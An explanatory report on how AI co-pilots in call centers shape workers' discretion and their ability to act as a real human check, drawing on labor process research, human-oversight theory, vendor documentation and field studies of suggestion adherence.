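# How AI co-pilots in call centers affect workers' discretion and human oversight

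## Control and discretion in call centers before AI co-pilots

Call center workers deal with customers by telephone or chat, usually with the customer's record on screen. Many now have an AI co-pilot, known in the industry as "agent assist", which is software that follows the live conversation and gives the worker suggestions, information, prompts or draft records. The worker can normally reject what the co-pilot proposes, so companies and lawmakers count the worker as the human check on the AI. How much of a check the worker provides depends on their discretion, meaning their practical freedom to decide what the problem is, what to say and in what order, what remedy to offer and how long to take.

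Employers limited call center workers' discretion long before they had AI. Supervisors listened to calls, manuals and scripts set out what workers should say, and by the 1990s computers were distributing and timing the calls. Researchers who studied these workplaces disagreed about how much judgment workers could still use. Their findings provide a baseline for assessing what a co-pilot changes.

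### What an employer buys

Labor process theory is the study of how employers turn the working time they buy into actual work, and how workers respond to that control. It starts from Karl Marx's distinction between labor power, the capacity to work that an employer buys, and labor, the work the employer still has to get out of it. Fernie and Metcalf (1998), in *(Not) Hanging on the Telephone*, describe a London office that collected parking fines by telephone and paid its staff for a 37.5-hour week. In those hours a worker can handle many calls or few, and can be patient or curt. The worker may want to save effort, or put it into something the employer does not value.

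Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) contains the field's best-known thesis, that managers control work by taking its planning away from the people who do it. Managers study a skilled job, break it into small tasks, fix a method for each and hand the tasks to cheaper workers who need to know little about the whole. This process, called deskilling, lowers the wage bill and makes each worker easier to replace, because management now holds the knowledge that once gave the worker some bargaining power. Braverman took the model from Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" of factories, which is why writers on call centers often refer to Taylorism.

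Factory methods of control were at first hard to apply to telephone work, because offices had no assembly line to set the pace and timing calls was cumbersome. The writer Simon Head argues that networked computers removed these obstacles, according to a book review from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2005).

*Resistance in the Digital Workplace* (Goldman, 2021), a history of call centers in the Bell telephone companies, describes how the job of Victoria Kintzer, a service representative at Bell of Pennsylvania, changed between the 1970s and 1994. In the 1970s Kintzer answered a telephone on her desk, pulled the customer's paper record from a filing cabinet beside it, and handled both orders and billing questions. If the record was in a colleague's cabinet, she walked over and stopped to chat. By 1994 an automatic system sent her sales calls with no pause between them and routed billing questions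 to lower-paid staff. Electronic scripts steered her toward selling extra products, and software logged the length of each call, the gaps between calls and her keystrokes.

Braverman would predict some of this, especially the lower-paid billing queue. But the 1994 job was also more complicated than the old one, with rates that varied by area, many more products and several software systems to use at once. The old job had rules too. A 1965 Bell of Pennsylvania job analysis required representatives to return within 90 seconds when they left their desks to find an answer, and to make four attempts at a sale on every new order. In the paper era, the company had no cheap way to check every call against the manual.

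Goldman's account of the earlier period should be read with some caution, because Goldman had worked in the research department of the workers' union and relied on the memories of people who stayed in the job for decades. The journalist Elinor Langer spent three months as a trainee at New York Telephone and found little autonomy there, as she wrote in 1970. Goldman suggests that the long-serving workers gained more freedom over time, and that they were comparing those years with the tighter control that followed.

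Richard Edwards, in *Contested Terrain* (1979), offered a vocabulary for the ways employers exert control, and Kintzer's working life has an example of each:

- Simple control is a boss in person. Kintzer's supervisor listened in on some of her calls, and she had to raise her hand to go to the bathroom.
- Technical control comes from the equipment. The automatic call distributor, a system that puts each waiting caller through to the next free worker, set Kintzer's pace in 1994 without anyone giving an order.
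- Bureaucratic control works through written rules, job grades and formal penalties. Bell had its detailed manuals, and later its sales quotas and time targets, with discipline for workers who missed them.

### The dispute over total control

Fernie and Metcalf studied four British organizations, three of them with call centers, to find out why firms pay people the way they do. The monitoring astonished them. Supervisors could listen to any conversation and see on a screen who was on a call, who was finishing paperwork and who was idle. The brochure for one software package was titled "Total control made easy".

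Fernie and Metcalf compared call centers to the panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in 1791. Its inmates sit in cells around a central tower and cannot tell when the guard is looking, so they behave as if the guard always is. Michel Foucault later made it a model of modern discipline. Fernie and Metcalf wrote that for call centers it "was truly the vision of the future", and that the computer screen had made the supervisor's power perfect.

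Their own cases are more varied than that. The table compares the three call centers.

| | Government IT help desk | Parking-fines office | Newspaper classified ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff taking calls | 80 | 27 | 40 |
| How calls arrived | Automatically, one after another | Automatically, one after another | Workers answered at their own pace |
| Guidance on the conversation | Script on the screen | Three weeks of training in questioning and pacing callers | No set script |
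| Time limit | Strict limits for logging and assigning each fault | 170 seconds a call | None |
| Largest possible bonus, as a share of basic pay | 7% | 20% | 53% |

The newspaper's staff had once followed a set script, but by the time of the study they had more discretion and helped callers with the wording and layout of their advertisements. Their employer could measure the revenue each worker brought in and based pay on it, so it had little reason to police the conversation. At the parking-fines office, which handled about 15,000 calls a year per worker, bonuses depended partly on handling time, and the office also rated staff on how well they could steer conversations to a quicker end. All three centers had computers and telephones that could be used to monitor workers closely. What each employer chose to measure and reward explains much of the difference in how freely workers could talk.

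Fernie and Metcalf also recorded ways around the system. Some workers took a call and stayed silent until the caller gave up. Others stayed on the line after the caller hung up so that nobody else could get through. The help desk counted "short calls" because workers could raise their totals by cutting people off early. The system therefore fell short of total control, since workers could satisfy its measurement without helping the customer.

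The other famous image of the period comes from two sociologists, Phil Taylor and Peter Bain. The title of Taylor and Bain (1999), *‘An assembly line in the head’*, refers to the strain of knowing that another call follows the moment one ends. The phrase describes a relentless pace but does not imply that workers had stopped resisting, and Taylor and Bain soon criticized the panopticon comparison directly. Bain and Taylor (2000), in *Entrapped by the ‘electronic panopticon’*, used evidence from a telecommunications call center to describe new forms of employee resistance, which are incompatible with the idea of perfect supervisory power. They also argued that the comparison mistakes managers' motive, which is to make a profit rather than to secure obedience for its own sake. If they are right, an employer will tolerate a good deal of disobedience that costs nothing and will press hardest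 where a worker's choices cost money.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Fernie and Metcalf showed what supervisors could see, while Bain and Taylor were concerned with what workers did despite being monitored. A company can record every second of a call and still not get the worker to handle it as managers want.

*Edwards revisited* (Callaghan and Thompson, 2001) explains why control in call centers could feel so complete. Callaghan and Thompson interviewed staff and managers at a company they call Telebank and observed its recruitment, training and daily work. Edwards had treated technical and bureaucratic control as separate systems, but Telebank's managers combined them. Callaghan and Thompson think this was partly meant to disguise the control, since a worker has no one to argue with when pressure seems to come from "the system". Workers and managers still came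 into conflict. AI suggestions raise the same problem, because a worker can ask a supervisor to justify an instruction but can hardly ask that of a line of text that appears during a call.

Management's own demands also conflicted. *Service Work in Consumer Capitalism* (Korczynski, Shire and colleagues, 2000) found that call centers expected workers to follow standard bureaucratic procedures and handle calls efficiently, but also to care about the customer. Managers used this appeal to care as a form of control, since a worker who identifies with customers needs less watching. It could backfire, because workers and managers differed systematically over who "the customer" was. One possible reason is that a worker talks to one caller at a time while a manager watches the whole queue, so an extra two minutes on a call helps that caller but makes everyone in the queue wait longer.

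Later work has mostly warned against generalizing. In *Work organization, control and the experience of work in call centres*, Taylor, Mulvey and colleagues (2002) compared nine streams of work in two call centers and concluded that call centers are not uniform. They also rejected optimistic accounts of how much control workers had. In *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecommunications call-center workers in Britain and Greece and found that they worried about new technology but tended to trace their complaints to managers, workplace culture and the company's business model. Dencik and colleagues warn that research on call centers has tended to overstate how total the control is. Interviews show how workers interpret their situation, but cannot establish what happens from moment to moment on a call.

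### What workers did during a call

In *Improvisational choreography in teleservice work*, Whalen, Whalen and Henderson (2002) complained that studies of call centers had discussed the work without examining it directly. They filmed sales staff at an American office-equipment company and analyzed in detail a single ten-minute call, in which a man from a school board asked for the prices of printing supplies.

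On the sound recording, the worker is friendly, unhurried and never at a loss. The film shows how much effort that took. The caller did not know his customer number, so the worker used a paper list to find a number that would bring up the same prices for any school board. The caller gave his name at the start, but the software would not accept a name until the worker had entered an account or serial number, so the worker wrote it on a notepad and used it minutes later. The software had room for only one machine's model number and the caller had two machines, so the worker wrote the model numbers on the notepad too. While reading out prices for one machine, with pauses for the caller to write them down, the worker leafed through a paper guide that the sales staff had devised themselves to find the order numbers for the other.

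The worker departed from the screen's built-in order so that the company would get its sale, which is not resistance in Bain and Taylor's sense. Whalen and colleagues call the result a kind of craft, and they doubt that "routine" is a good word for work that looks smooth only because the worker keeps repairing it. Their case is good evidence that a call can sound scripted when it is not. But it is a single call, from a center where managers cared more about sales than about call length, and they leave open how far their findings apply to stricter centers.

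Departures from the prescribed call therefore served quite different purposes. Staying silent until a customer hangs up protects the worker but leaves the customer without help, while writing a name on a notepad makes up for a flaw in the software. A count of how often workers broke procedure would not distinguish between the two, and counts of how often workers override an AI have the same problem.

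### Five decisions in one refund call

Discretion is easier to examine in parts. Suppose a customer calls a shop to ask for a refund on a kettle that stopped working. She ordered it five weeks ago, and the shop gives refunds for 30 days. The worker who takes the call has five things to decide.

Call center workers immediately face a choice of wording. Customers will react differently to "You're outside the refund period" and "Let me see what I can do, because the refund period may have passed," though the two convey nearly the same fact. Companies have long tried to settle the wording in advance. Langer's instructor at New York Telephone taught trainees to reply "I'll be very glad to help you sir" if a customer told them to drop dead.

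The worker can also choose the sequence of the conversation, for example by asking for the order number first or letting the customer finish her story. Software of the kind Whalen and colleagues studied fixes the sequence in which the worker types information, so the worker has to fit the conversation around it.

Diagnosis means judging what the problem is. The kettle may have a fault, the customer may be using it wrongly, or the dates may be the problem. If the parcel took three weeks to arrive, she has had the kettle for only two weeks, and a refund period that runs from delivery is still open. At the government help desk, a fixed questionnaire guided this step.

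Employers often decide which remedy a customer gets, such as a refund, replacement, repair or voucher, even when they leave other decisions to workers. Bell's representatives did varied work but needed a supervisor's approval to disconnect a customer who had not paid.

Call center workers want to decide how long to spend on a call, but time limits can limit that choice. Looking up a delivery date may take another minute, and one parking-fines office allowed less than three minutes for the whole call.

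The time a worker has affects the other four decisions. A worker in a hurry will skip the delivery record, accept "bought five weeks ago" as the diagnosis and apply the 30-day rule, all without breaking procedure. Workers can also have discretion over some decisions and not others. A company may let its staff talk as they please but give them no say over refunds, or the reverse. A claim that call-center workers "have discretion" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the decision.

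### When the worker is a real check

With a co-pilot on the same call, the worker sees the message "Order placed 35 days ago. Decline the refund and offer a voucher." Because the worker can follow or ignore this message, they are a human in the loop, a person who can approve, change or stop an AI system's output before or while it takes effect. Being in the loop does not show that the worker used any judgment. A worker who reads the message aloud without thinking about it is a rubber stamp, someone who formally approves an AI system's output without exercising judgment over it. If the worker instead checks the delivery date, finds that the parcel came promptly and then declines the refund, they have made a real decision, though the record of the call may look the same in both cases.

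Courts and regulators have their own definitions of meaningful human involvement. As a working test for the workplace, four conditions separate real oversight from its appearance:

1. The person can notice an error. On the refund call, the delivery date has to be somewhere the worker can find it, and the worker has to know that it matters.
2. The person has time to act, which here means the extra minute.
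3. The person has authority to choose otherwise. The system must let the worker grant the refund, or get it granted.
4. The person is not penalized for doing so. If the longer call or the unsuggested answer lowers a bonus or a score, and software may now grade every call, then the worker pays for being right.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of human oversight of AI, starting from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. It defines people overseeing an AI system as effective if and only if they have causal power (can make a difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (know enough about the situation), self-control (can decide on an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (want to do the job properly). It treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends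 on the setting.

Noticing an error is part of epistemic access, and authority is part of causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn that a person's authority may consist only of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the workplace ignores by default. A "reject" button that does not change the refund would be a pseudo-option.

Time and penalties fit less neatly into the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set. They treat time pressure as something that damages those conditions rather than as a condition itself, mostly because a hurried person cannot learn enough about the case, and in extreme cases because the chance to intervene passes before the person can use it. In a call center the employer sets the time, often to the second, so time should be listed separately in the workplace test. As for penalties, Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from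 options that are real but unattractive, so a worker who would lose a bonus by overriding the AI still has causal power. The penalty instead affects the worker's intentions. They expect, for instance, that people who must file a report after each override, and who doubt they could explain themselves, will sometimes let the output stand. The workplace test examines the employer's incentives instead of the worker's motives, because an outsider can inspect incentives and a company can change them.

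A worker could meet all four workplace conditions and still be exhausted, bored or indifferent, which Sterz and colleagues would count against effective oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on their definition, adds that designers may be unable to stop a person with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

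Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On their account, a worker who lacks any one of these is not responsible for failing to stop an error, regardless of who counts as having approved it under the company's procedures. They wrote about high-risk AI systems, but their reasoning does not depend on the size of the stakes, so it also applies to a refund on a kettle.

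### Three positions

People in call centers meet AI output in three positions, and the four conditions bind differently in each.

A worker who receives suggestions from the software hears the customer, speaks the final words and can catch a mistake before it does any harm, if the call leaves time for it. But Sterz and colleagues describe a conflict that arises when one person both uses an AI system to make decisions and is supposed to guard against its faults. Their example is a hiring manager who has to find the best candidates and also correct the system's unfairness. Similarly, a call-center worker has to finish the call quickly with the software's help while also distrusting the software.

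When a worker supervises an AI, the AI talks to the customer and the worker watches, perhaps several conversations at once. The worker takes over after an escalation, which is the transfer of a conversation from an AI system to a person. Either the software or a person may trigger it. The worker may have full authority to step in and still arrive too late, or without knowing what has happened. Staying attentive is also a problem. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

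A manager reviews AI scores after the call has ended. Each score is a grade on a worker, so an error usually hurts the worker. The manager generally has the authority to correct the grade, and no customer is waiting on the line. Noticing an error is harder than correcting it, because the manager has to listen to the recording and may hear the call differently after seeing a low score. Sterz and colleagues describe this effect in judges, who become more likely to judge a defendant a high risk after seeing a high risk score. One remedy they discuss is to show people the AI's output only after they have made up their own minds, which for the manager would mean hearing the call before seeing the score.

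## What an AI co-pilot does during a call

The message telling the worker to decline the kettle refund comes from the last in a chain of programs, each of which uses the previous one's output. Suppose the customer ordered the kettle on October 9, received it on October 30, and calls on November 13. The shop allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, so she is well within the limit. The co-pilot has access to her order but not to the courier's records, so it takes the delivery date from the conversation. She says the kettle "only came on the thirtieth", but the software transcribes this as "thirteenth". The co-pilot therefore calculates that she has had the kettle for 31 days, one day over the limit.

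| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Effect of the wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Sound from the call | Text, about a second later | "Thirtieth" becomes "thirteenth" |
| Classification | The latest text | A label such as "refund request", or a search question | The search is for refunds after 31 days |
| Retrieval | The label or question | Company documents and the customer's order | The article on late returns comes up |
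| Drafting | Conversation, documents, order | A suggested answer | "Delivered 31 days ago. Decline the refund and offer a voucher." |
| Display | The suggested answer | A card on the worker's screen | The date looks like a fact from the order |
| Response | The card and the customer's voice | What the worker says | The worker refuses, unless they remember the real date or look it up |
| Record | The transcript of the whole call | A summary, form entries and a category for the call | The file shows a late request and a correct refusal |

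The case is invented, but the steps are common. *Redefining CX with Agentic AI* (2025), a case study of a voice co-pilot called Minerva CQ, lists most of them, and Google Cloud offers several as separate features. Suppliers' manuals, such as NiCE's *Create Copilot for Agents Profiles* and the setup guide from Genesys, give more detail. They are good evidence of what a product can do, but not of how well it works or which settings a particular company has chosen.

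### Turning speech into text

Engineers usually measure transcription by its word error rate, the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, tested 12 freely available speech recognition models on 129 hours of role-played service calls in 14 accents of English. The models' average error rate was 6.2% for Australian speakers and 7.1% for general American speakers, but 14.1% for Scottish and 14.8% for Singaporean speakers. Even the most accurate model made more than twice as many errors with Scottish speakers as with Australians. Most speakers were in quiet rooms at home, so the software would probably make more errors with a customer calling from a busy street.

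An average over all words also doesn't show which words are wrong. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) notes that a lost "the" and a changed digit add about the same amount to the error rate, though only the digit is likely to put a false value in a record. Names and numbers are hard because the software cannot guess them from the rest of the sentence. *Auto Review* (Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues, 2025) studied 9,456 calls in which an AI system phoned insurance companies to check what a patient's policy covered. During the calls, the system wrongly recorded 10.8% of the insurance representatives' names, 9.8% of group numbers and 12.9% of reference numbers. Typical errors were "Rina" for "Sabrina" and a long number with a zero missing. Qamar and colleagues chose these three fields because they needed correcting most often, so the rates apply only to the most error-prone parts of a record.

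### Working out what the customer wants

Genesys calls the customer's goal an "intent". The administrators who configure the software for a company write a list of intents, with at least five sample phrases for each. A model compares what the customer says with the list and gives each possible match a confidence score. It reports an intent only if the score reaches a threshold, which Genesys sets at 0.4 by default. Lowering the threshold catches more real matches but also produces more false ones. Rules link each intent to a help article, a stock reply or a page of a script. If no rule applies, the software searches the company's documents.

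The kettle customer's call could fit either "refund" or "faulty product". If the software picks "refund", the worker gets the 30-day rule and may never see the article about faults, which might offer a free repair long after 30 days. The software has in effect classified the problem before the worker has, using a list that somebody else wrote.

NiCE's product turns the customer's words into a search question. By default, it uses only what the customer has said since the last question it found, so "What about the warranty for that?" becomes a search for "What about the warranty?", with no mention of the product. Administrators can have the software keep track of earlier questions, and also of its own earlier answers. NiCE warns that a wrong answer may then lead to another later in the call, and that workers can't see or edit what the software has stored.

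### Finding documents and writing the suggestion

Most co-pilots answer questions by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. A transcription error can spoil the search. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) compared systems' answers to typed general-knowledge questions with their answers when synthetic voices read the same questions in four accents. Each question required facts from several documents. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by how well their words matched the right answer. On one of three sets of questions, a Nigerian accent lowered the score by 0.104 with the simplest search method and by 0.142 with the most elaborate. The elaborate method still gave better answers overall, but its score fell more because it used the question several times, so a garbled name caused errors at more than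 one point. Garbled names and similar terms accounted for most of the lost answers on all three sets.

These were not service calls, but call center searches also depend on a few exact terms, such as order numbers. One wrong digit brings up another customer's order or none at all.

The language model's draft can contain something that has no basis in the call, or it can repeat an error from the transcript. *FECT* (2025), a study of AI claims about call-center conversations, gives an example of the first problem, in which the recording was only a voicemail. When asked what the customer had called about, the model answered "the management system". The kettle draft has the second problem. It matches the bad transcript, so a program that checks it against the transcript will find nothing to correct. Qamar and colleagues had this problem when they used AI models to review the values from their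 insurance calls. Errors in the transcripts led the reviewing models to approve wrong values and miss correct ones.

Administrators also choose the draft's tone. NiCE offers options such as "formal", "empathetic" and "confident", and its sample confident reply includes a promise that the problem will be fixed. A worker who reads that reply aloud makes the promise to the customer, whether or not the company can keep it.

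On the phone, the worker at least has to say the suggested answer aloud. In a chat, NiCE gives the worker one button that puts the suggested answer in the reply box for editing and another that sends it unchanged. It records any answer the worker sends as "liked", whether or not the worker read it. Adherence figures, which measure the share of suggestions that workers use, also don't show whether workers read them first.

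*Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer support system that shows the worker two drafts. The worker marks the better one, records whether they used it, judges whether the documents it was based on were relevant, and adds any missing information. These steps give the worker a reason to look at the evidence, but also more to do while a customer waits.

### Writing the record

When the conversation ends, the co-pilot writes up what happened. Genesys's product gives the worker a draft summary, a suggested reason for the contact, a suggested resolution and up to three suggested "wrap-up codes", the categories companies use to count their calls. The worker selects one code by hand. The product described in Twilio's *Agent Copilot* also labels the customer's mood and can send the notes straight to the company's own database. It sends one message when it creates a note and another when somebody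 updates it, so a worker's correction reaches the database only if the company has set up its database to accept both messages.

A summary can also cover only part of the call. Genesys' *Agents can create interaction summaries on demand* describes a button that generates a summary while the customer is still on the line. The software does not write another one at the end, so the worker has to add whatever came up later. If the kettle customer mentions the slow delivery again just before hanging up, the worker can easily forget to add it.

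NiCE's product fills in forms during the call, adding entries within a few seconds of the customer giving the information, without the worker having to accept them. If the customer corrects herself, the software updates the entry, but it never overwrites anything the worker typed or changed. If a value does not fit the field, the software leaves the field empty without alerting the worker. The worker submits the form and is supposed to review the entries first.

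Such drafts can save a lot of typing. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt-advice charity, used a language model to write letters confirming what an adviser had told a client. According to the charity's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, advisers tested it on more than 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed only minor edits, which took less than two or three minutes. These are the charity's own results, and they do not include how many errors the advisers missed. The advisers also had a few minutes to edit each letter, which call-center workers may not have when another call is waiting.

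### How strongly each feature binds the worker

Calling all of these features "suggestions" hides large differences. They can be sorted by what a worker has to do to depart from them.

| Type of feature | Example | How the worker departs from it | Decisions it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background information | Live transcript, running summary, mood label | By ignoring it | Diagnosis |
| Optional text | Suggested answer, stock reply | By saying something else | Wording, remedy |
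| Default | Pre-filled form, draft summary | By noticing the error and changing it | Diagnosis and remedy, as the record shows them |
| Checklist | List of things to say, which the software ticks off | By leaving an item unticked where a supervisor may see it | Wording, sequence |
| Mandatory step | Required question, supervisor's approval | Only by going outside the process | Sequence, remedy, time |

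All five types also take up workers' time, because workers read, edit and tick boxes during the call or the paperwork that follows.

Defaults, such as pre-filled forms, take effect unless the worker changes them, whereas a worker who ignores a suggested answer has to come up with their own. A setting can determine whether the same content is a suggestion or a default. Comm100's *How to auto wrap up a chat* describes two options for the form that closes a chat, both initially off. With "auto suggest", the worker clicks a button to put the AI's values into the form. With "auto submit", the software fills in and submits the values when the chat ends, although workers can still edit them before saving. NiCE's automated tasks can similarly either wait for the worker to start them or run on their own. NiCE advises companies to let tasks run on their own only for routine, low-risk steps, and to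 leave the worker in charge of anything the customer experiences directly.

Some co-pilots also use checklists to track what the worker says. *Work with agent checklists*, a Genesys guide, explains that administrators write the items and a language model can tick them off based on the worker's words. Sample items include acknowledging the customer's concern and following every step to verify identity. The guide recommends replacing "Be polite" with "Greet the customer by name and thank them at the end of the call", because software can check the second more easily. The new wording is clearer, but it also replaces the worker's judgment about how to be polite with a set form of words. In May 2026, Genesys (2026) announced a further option to tick an item only if the worker has used an exact phrase.

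There are good reasons for some of this. Genesys's *Agent checklists in Copilot* (2025) notes that workers in banking and insurance have to say certain things in a certain order, and that their employers may face penalties if they do not. But a tick is weak evidence that the worker did the job well. The software evaluates only what the worker says, so on the kettle call it could tick "asked for the delivery date" whatever the customer answered. Jones (2025) reported in *Agent Checklists*, a post on a Genesys customer forum, that the system also ticked unexpected items unless the instructions for each were very clear and did not overlap.

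A mandatory step can apply to a supervisor instead of the worker who talks to the customer. Caddy, a British government co-pilot for customer service advisers, sends each AI answer to a supervisor first. *Introducing Caddy* explains that the adviser sees the answer only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments. This lets a second person use their knowledge to check the draft before it reaches the customer, but the adviser has to wait. It also leaves the adviser with less to decide, and may make them less inclined to question an answer that someone senior has already approved.

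A feature can constrain workers more than its official type suggests. For example, if automated call scoring deducts points for skipping an optional prompt, the worker has good reason to treat it as compulsory.

### Who controls the settings

Administrators make most of the choices that determine a feature's type. In the products described here, they choose which documents the software may search, its confidence threshold, what triggers a suggestion, what the checklists contain and whether workers can edit a summary. Workers can typically run their own searches, edit drafts and rate answers, though in several cases only if an administrator has allowed it. In NiCE's product, administrators can apply "locked" filters that limit which articles the co-pilot uses. They can also hide these filters from workers, and NiCE confirms that the software still applies them.

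Some settings hide the co-pilot's output from the worker. NiCE's co-pilot can write summaries without showing them to the worker, and Twilio's *Agent Copilot for administrators (public beta)* lets companies hide the mood label or the notes. Workers cannot correct summaries of their own calls if they cannot see them.

A company can also set how long a worker sees the summary. NiCE's product can show it on a card that stays up until a timer runs out after the call, and NiCE gives 45 seconds as an example. NiCE also offers an on-screen notice, with sample text telling workers always to check that an answer is correct before sending it. If a company uses both, workers are responsible for checking answers, but the timer and the hidden filters determine how much they can check.

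### A power-grid call center in China

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, studied how workers deal with an AI assistant at the call center of a power company in southern China. They spent a week there and interviewed 13 customer service representatives, including two team leaders. The assistant, which the company had recently introduced, transcribed calls, labeled customers' emotions and filled in forms.

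The workers valued the transcript most, mainly as a memory aid. One worker could not always remember a full address after hearing it once, so they scrolled back to find it and used it to identify the right electricity meter. They also kept notes in a separate document but relied mostly on the transcript, and said they "really can't do without it". When their headset failed during one call and they could speak but not hear, they continued by reading the customer's words on the screen.

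The transcript was unreliable for some of the details workers most wanted. The software split phone numbers into pieces, so workers had to retype them. It often failed to transcribe strong accents and Cantonese correctly. One worker said that on calls of over 30 minutes it might transcribe only the first 10 or 15, and such calls tended to be the ones where the customer was upset or had many questions.

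Forms needed even more attention. The assistant suggested an address and then chose the local power-supply unit to match, which affected who would get the job. A team leader with ten years' experience warned that accepting the suggestions unchecked would lead to many errors. Workers had to make corrections in a pop-up window that opened every time they clicked on the field. The draft descriptions of the customer's problem were often long and generic, while the company wanted its own standard terms. The team leader thought typing a sentence or two from scratch could be quicker than cutting the draft down.

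Most workers ignored the emotion labels and thought they could easily tell how a customer felt from the call itself. One complained that the software based its labels on volume and mislabeled a normal speaking voice as a bad attitude.

Workers seem to have dismissed the software most readily when they had better evidence of their own. They could hear when a customer was angry, so a wrong label was obvious. An address heard once, several minutes earlier, is much harder to remember, so they relied on the transcript for it. The worker with the broken headset had no independent evidence. If the software had written down the wrong street, the worker would have read it, repeated it and perhaps entered it in the form without any reason to suspect an error.

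Qin and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. It covers a single site, and they had no usage logs, so "mostly ignored" is based on workers' own reports. People may also behave differently when researchers are watching. The lead author works for the power company, though outside researchers collected and analyzed the data. Nine of the 13 workers had held the job for a year or less, which might help explain why they found a memory aid so useful. The study doesn't show how often workers missed errors, because nobody compared the finished forms with call recordings.

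### Why the person who reads the draft may be unable to check it

To check the kettle suggestion, the worker needs to know the shop's refund rule and the delivery date. Co-pilots are better at supplying evidence for the rule than for the date. NiCE's product can show links to the articles behind an answer, and a worker who opens one will find that the shop does give refunds for 30 days. The link makes the suggestion look sound, although the error is not in the rule.

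Even when a co-pilot cites evidence for a rule, the evidence can be incomplete. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) tested software that reads a written customer-service case and gives the worker step-by-step guidance with supporting quotations from the company's documents. A language model acting as judge rated the guidance equivalent to a human-approved answer in 99.2% of 132 real cases, but the quotations were enough to reconstruct the procedure in only 83.3%. In at least 21 cases, therefore, the judge accepted the guidance but a reader could not have confirmed it from the quotations alone. The same reader would have had trouble spotting the rare case that was wrong. Workers who find that guidance with incomplete support is usually correct will reasonably learn to accept it.

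The obvious place to check the date is the transcript, where the error began. The form, the suggestion and the summary all match the transcript because they are based on it, but to a busy worker they look like separate confirmations. The independent sources are the worker's own memory of what the customer said, the courier's record and the customer herself. People who come to the case later have fewer of these. For example, a worker who takes over a transferred call may get an AI summary of the conversation, but never heard the customer say "thirtieth".

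During the call, the worker can check the date most easily by asking the customer to confirm it, which takes a few seconds. But the worker has to suspect the date first, and nothing on the card suggests that it is wrong. The customer's answer also may not correct the co-pilot. NiCE's administrators decide whether suggestions draw on the worker's words as well as the customer's. If that setting is off and the worker asks, "So it came on the thirtieth?", the software would have only the customer's "yes" to work from.

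## How often workers follow, edit or ignore suggestions

Workers who cannot easily check a suggestion can still decline to use it, and they often do. Researchers in two large field studies used software logs to measure how often workers used suggestions. At an American software company in 2020 and 2021, workers followed 38% of the AI's suggestions on average. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024, workers used the AI's text in about a fifth of their chats. Workers at both companies relied on the AI more over time. At the software company, even the best workers did so, and their service got slightly worse.

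### What an adherence rate counts

Researchers measure adherence, the share of suggestions that workers use, in different ways. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) counted individual suggestions at the software company. They treated a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar, and they excluded messages for which the AI offered nothing. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted whole chats at Alibaba. They treated a worker as having used the AI in a chat if the worker sent the AI's text, with or without changes.

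Suppose a worker handles five chats, receives four suggestions in each and uses one per chat. The software company's measure would be 25%, because the worker used five of the 20 suggestions. Alibaba's would be 100%, because the worker used a suggestion in every chat. The two companies' figures therefore can't show whose workers were more independent.

Counting similar text as adherence also fails to separate workers who relied on the AI from those who simply agreed with it. One of the software company's typical suggestions was "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". A worker who would have typed nearly the same words anyway counts as having followed the AI. This probably happened often, because the AI had learned from the company's own chats. Ignored suggestions are ambiguous too, since the worker may have read and rejected them or never looked at them. Adherence alone can't measure workers'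 judgment either, because following a bad suggestion raises it as much as following a good one.

The adherence rate also leaves out cases where the AI made no suggestion. At the software company, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that 30% to 40% of chats normally had no suggestions, so workers there wrote more of their own replies than the 38% adherence rate might imply.

### A help desk that adopted AI in stages

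The software company's customers were small American businesses, and about half of their questions concerned payroll, taxes or access to their accounts. Most of the workers who answered them were in the Philippines. A chat took around 40 minutes, and workers spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's take-home pay. The bonuses depended on targets such as chats per hour and the share of problems solved.

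The supplier built the AI on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model and trained it further on past support chats. These were labeled with how long each chat took and whether it solved the problem, and the supplier gave extra weight to chats by the best workers. The tool drafted replies and linked to technical documents. Workers could send a draft, edit it or ignore it.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people ran the three-hour training sessions that each worker first had to attend, and the budget limited the number of users. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid making customers wait. On average, 5% of a team's workers had the tool in October 2020, and 70% had it by January 2021.

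This uneven start allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to measure how each worker's results changed after getting the tool, then subtract the change over the same months among workers without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affects everyone at once, such as tax season, and of lasting differences between workers. The result would still be misleading if managers had given the tool first to people who were about to improve anyway. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date when anyone on a worker's team first got access, and found effects at least as large. The company had also run a small randomized pilot with about 50 workers, which gave similar results, although the records did not identify its control group.

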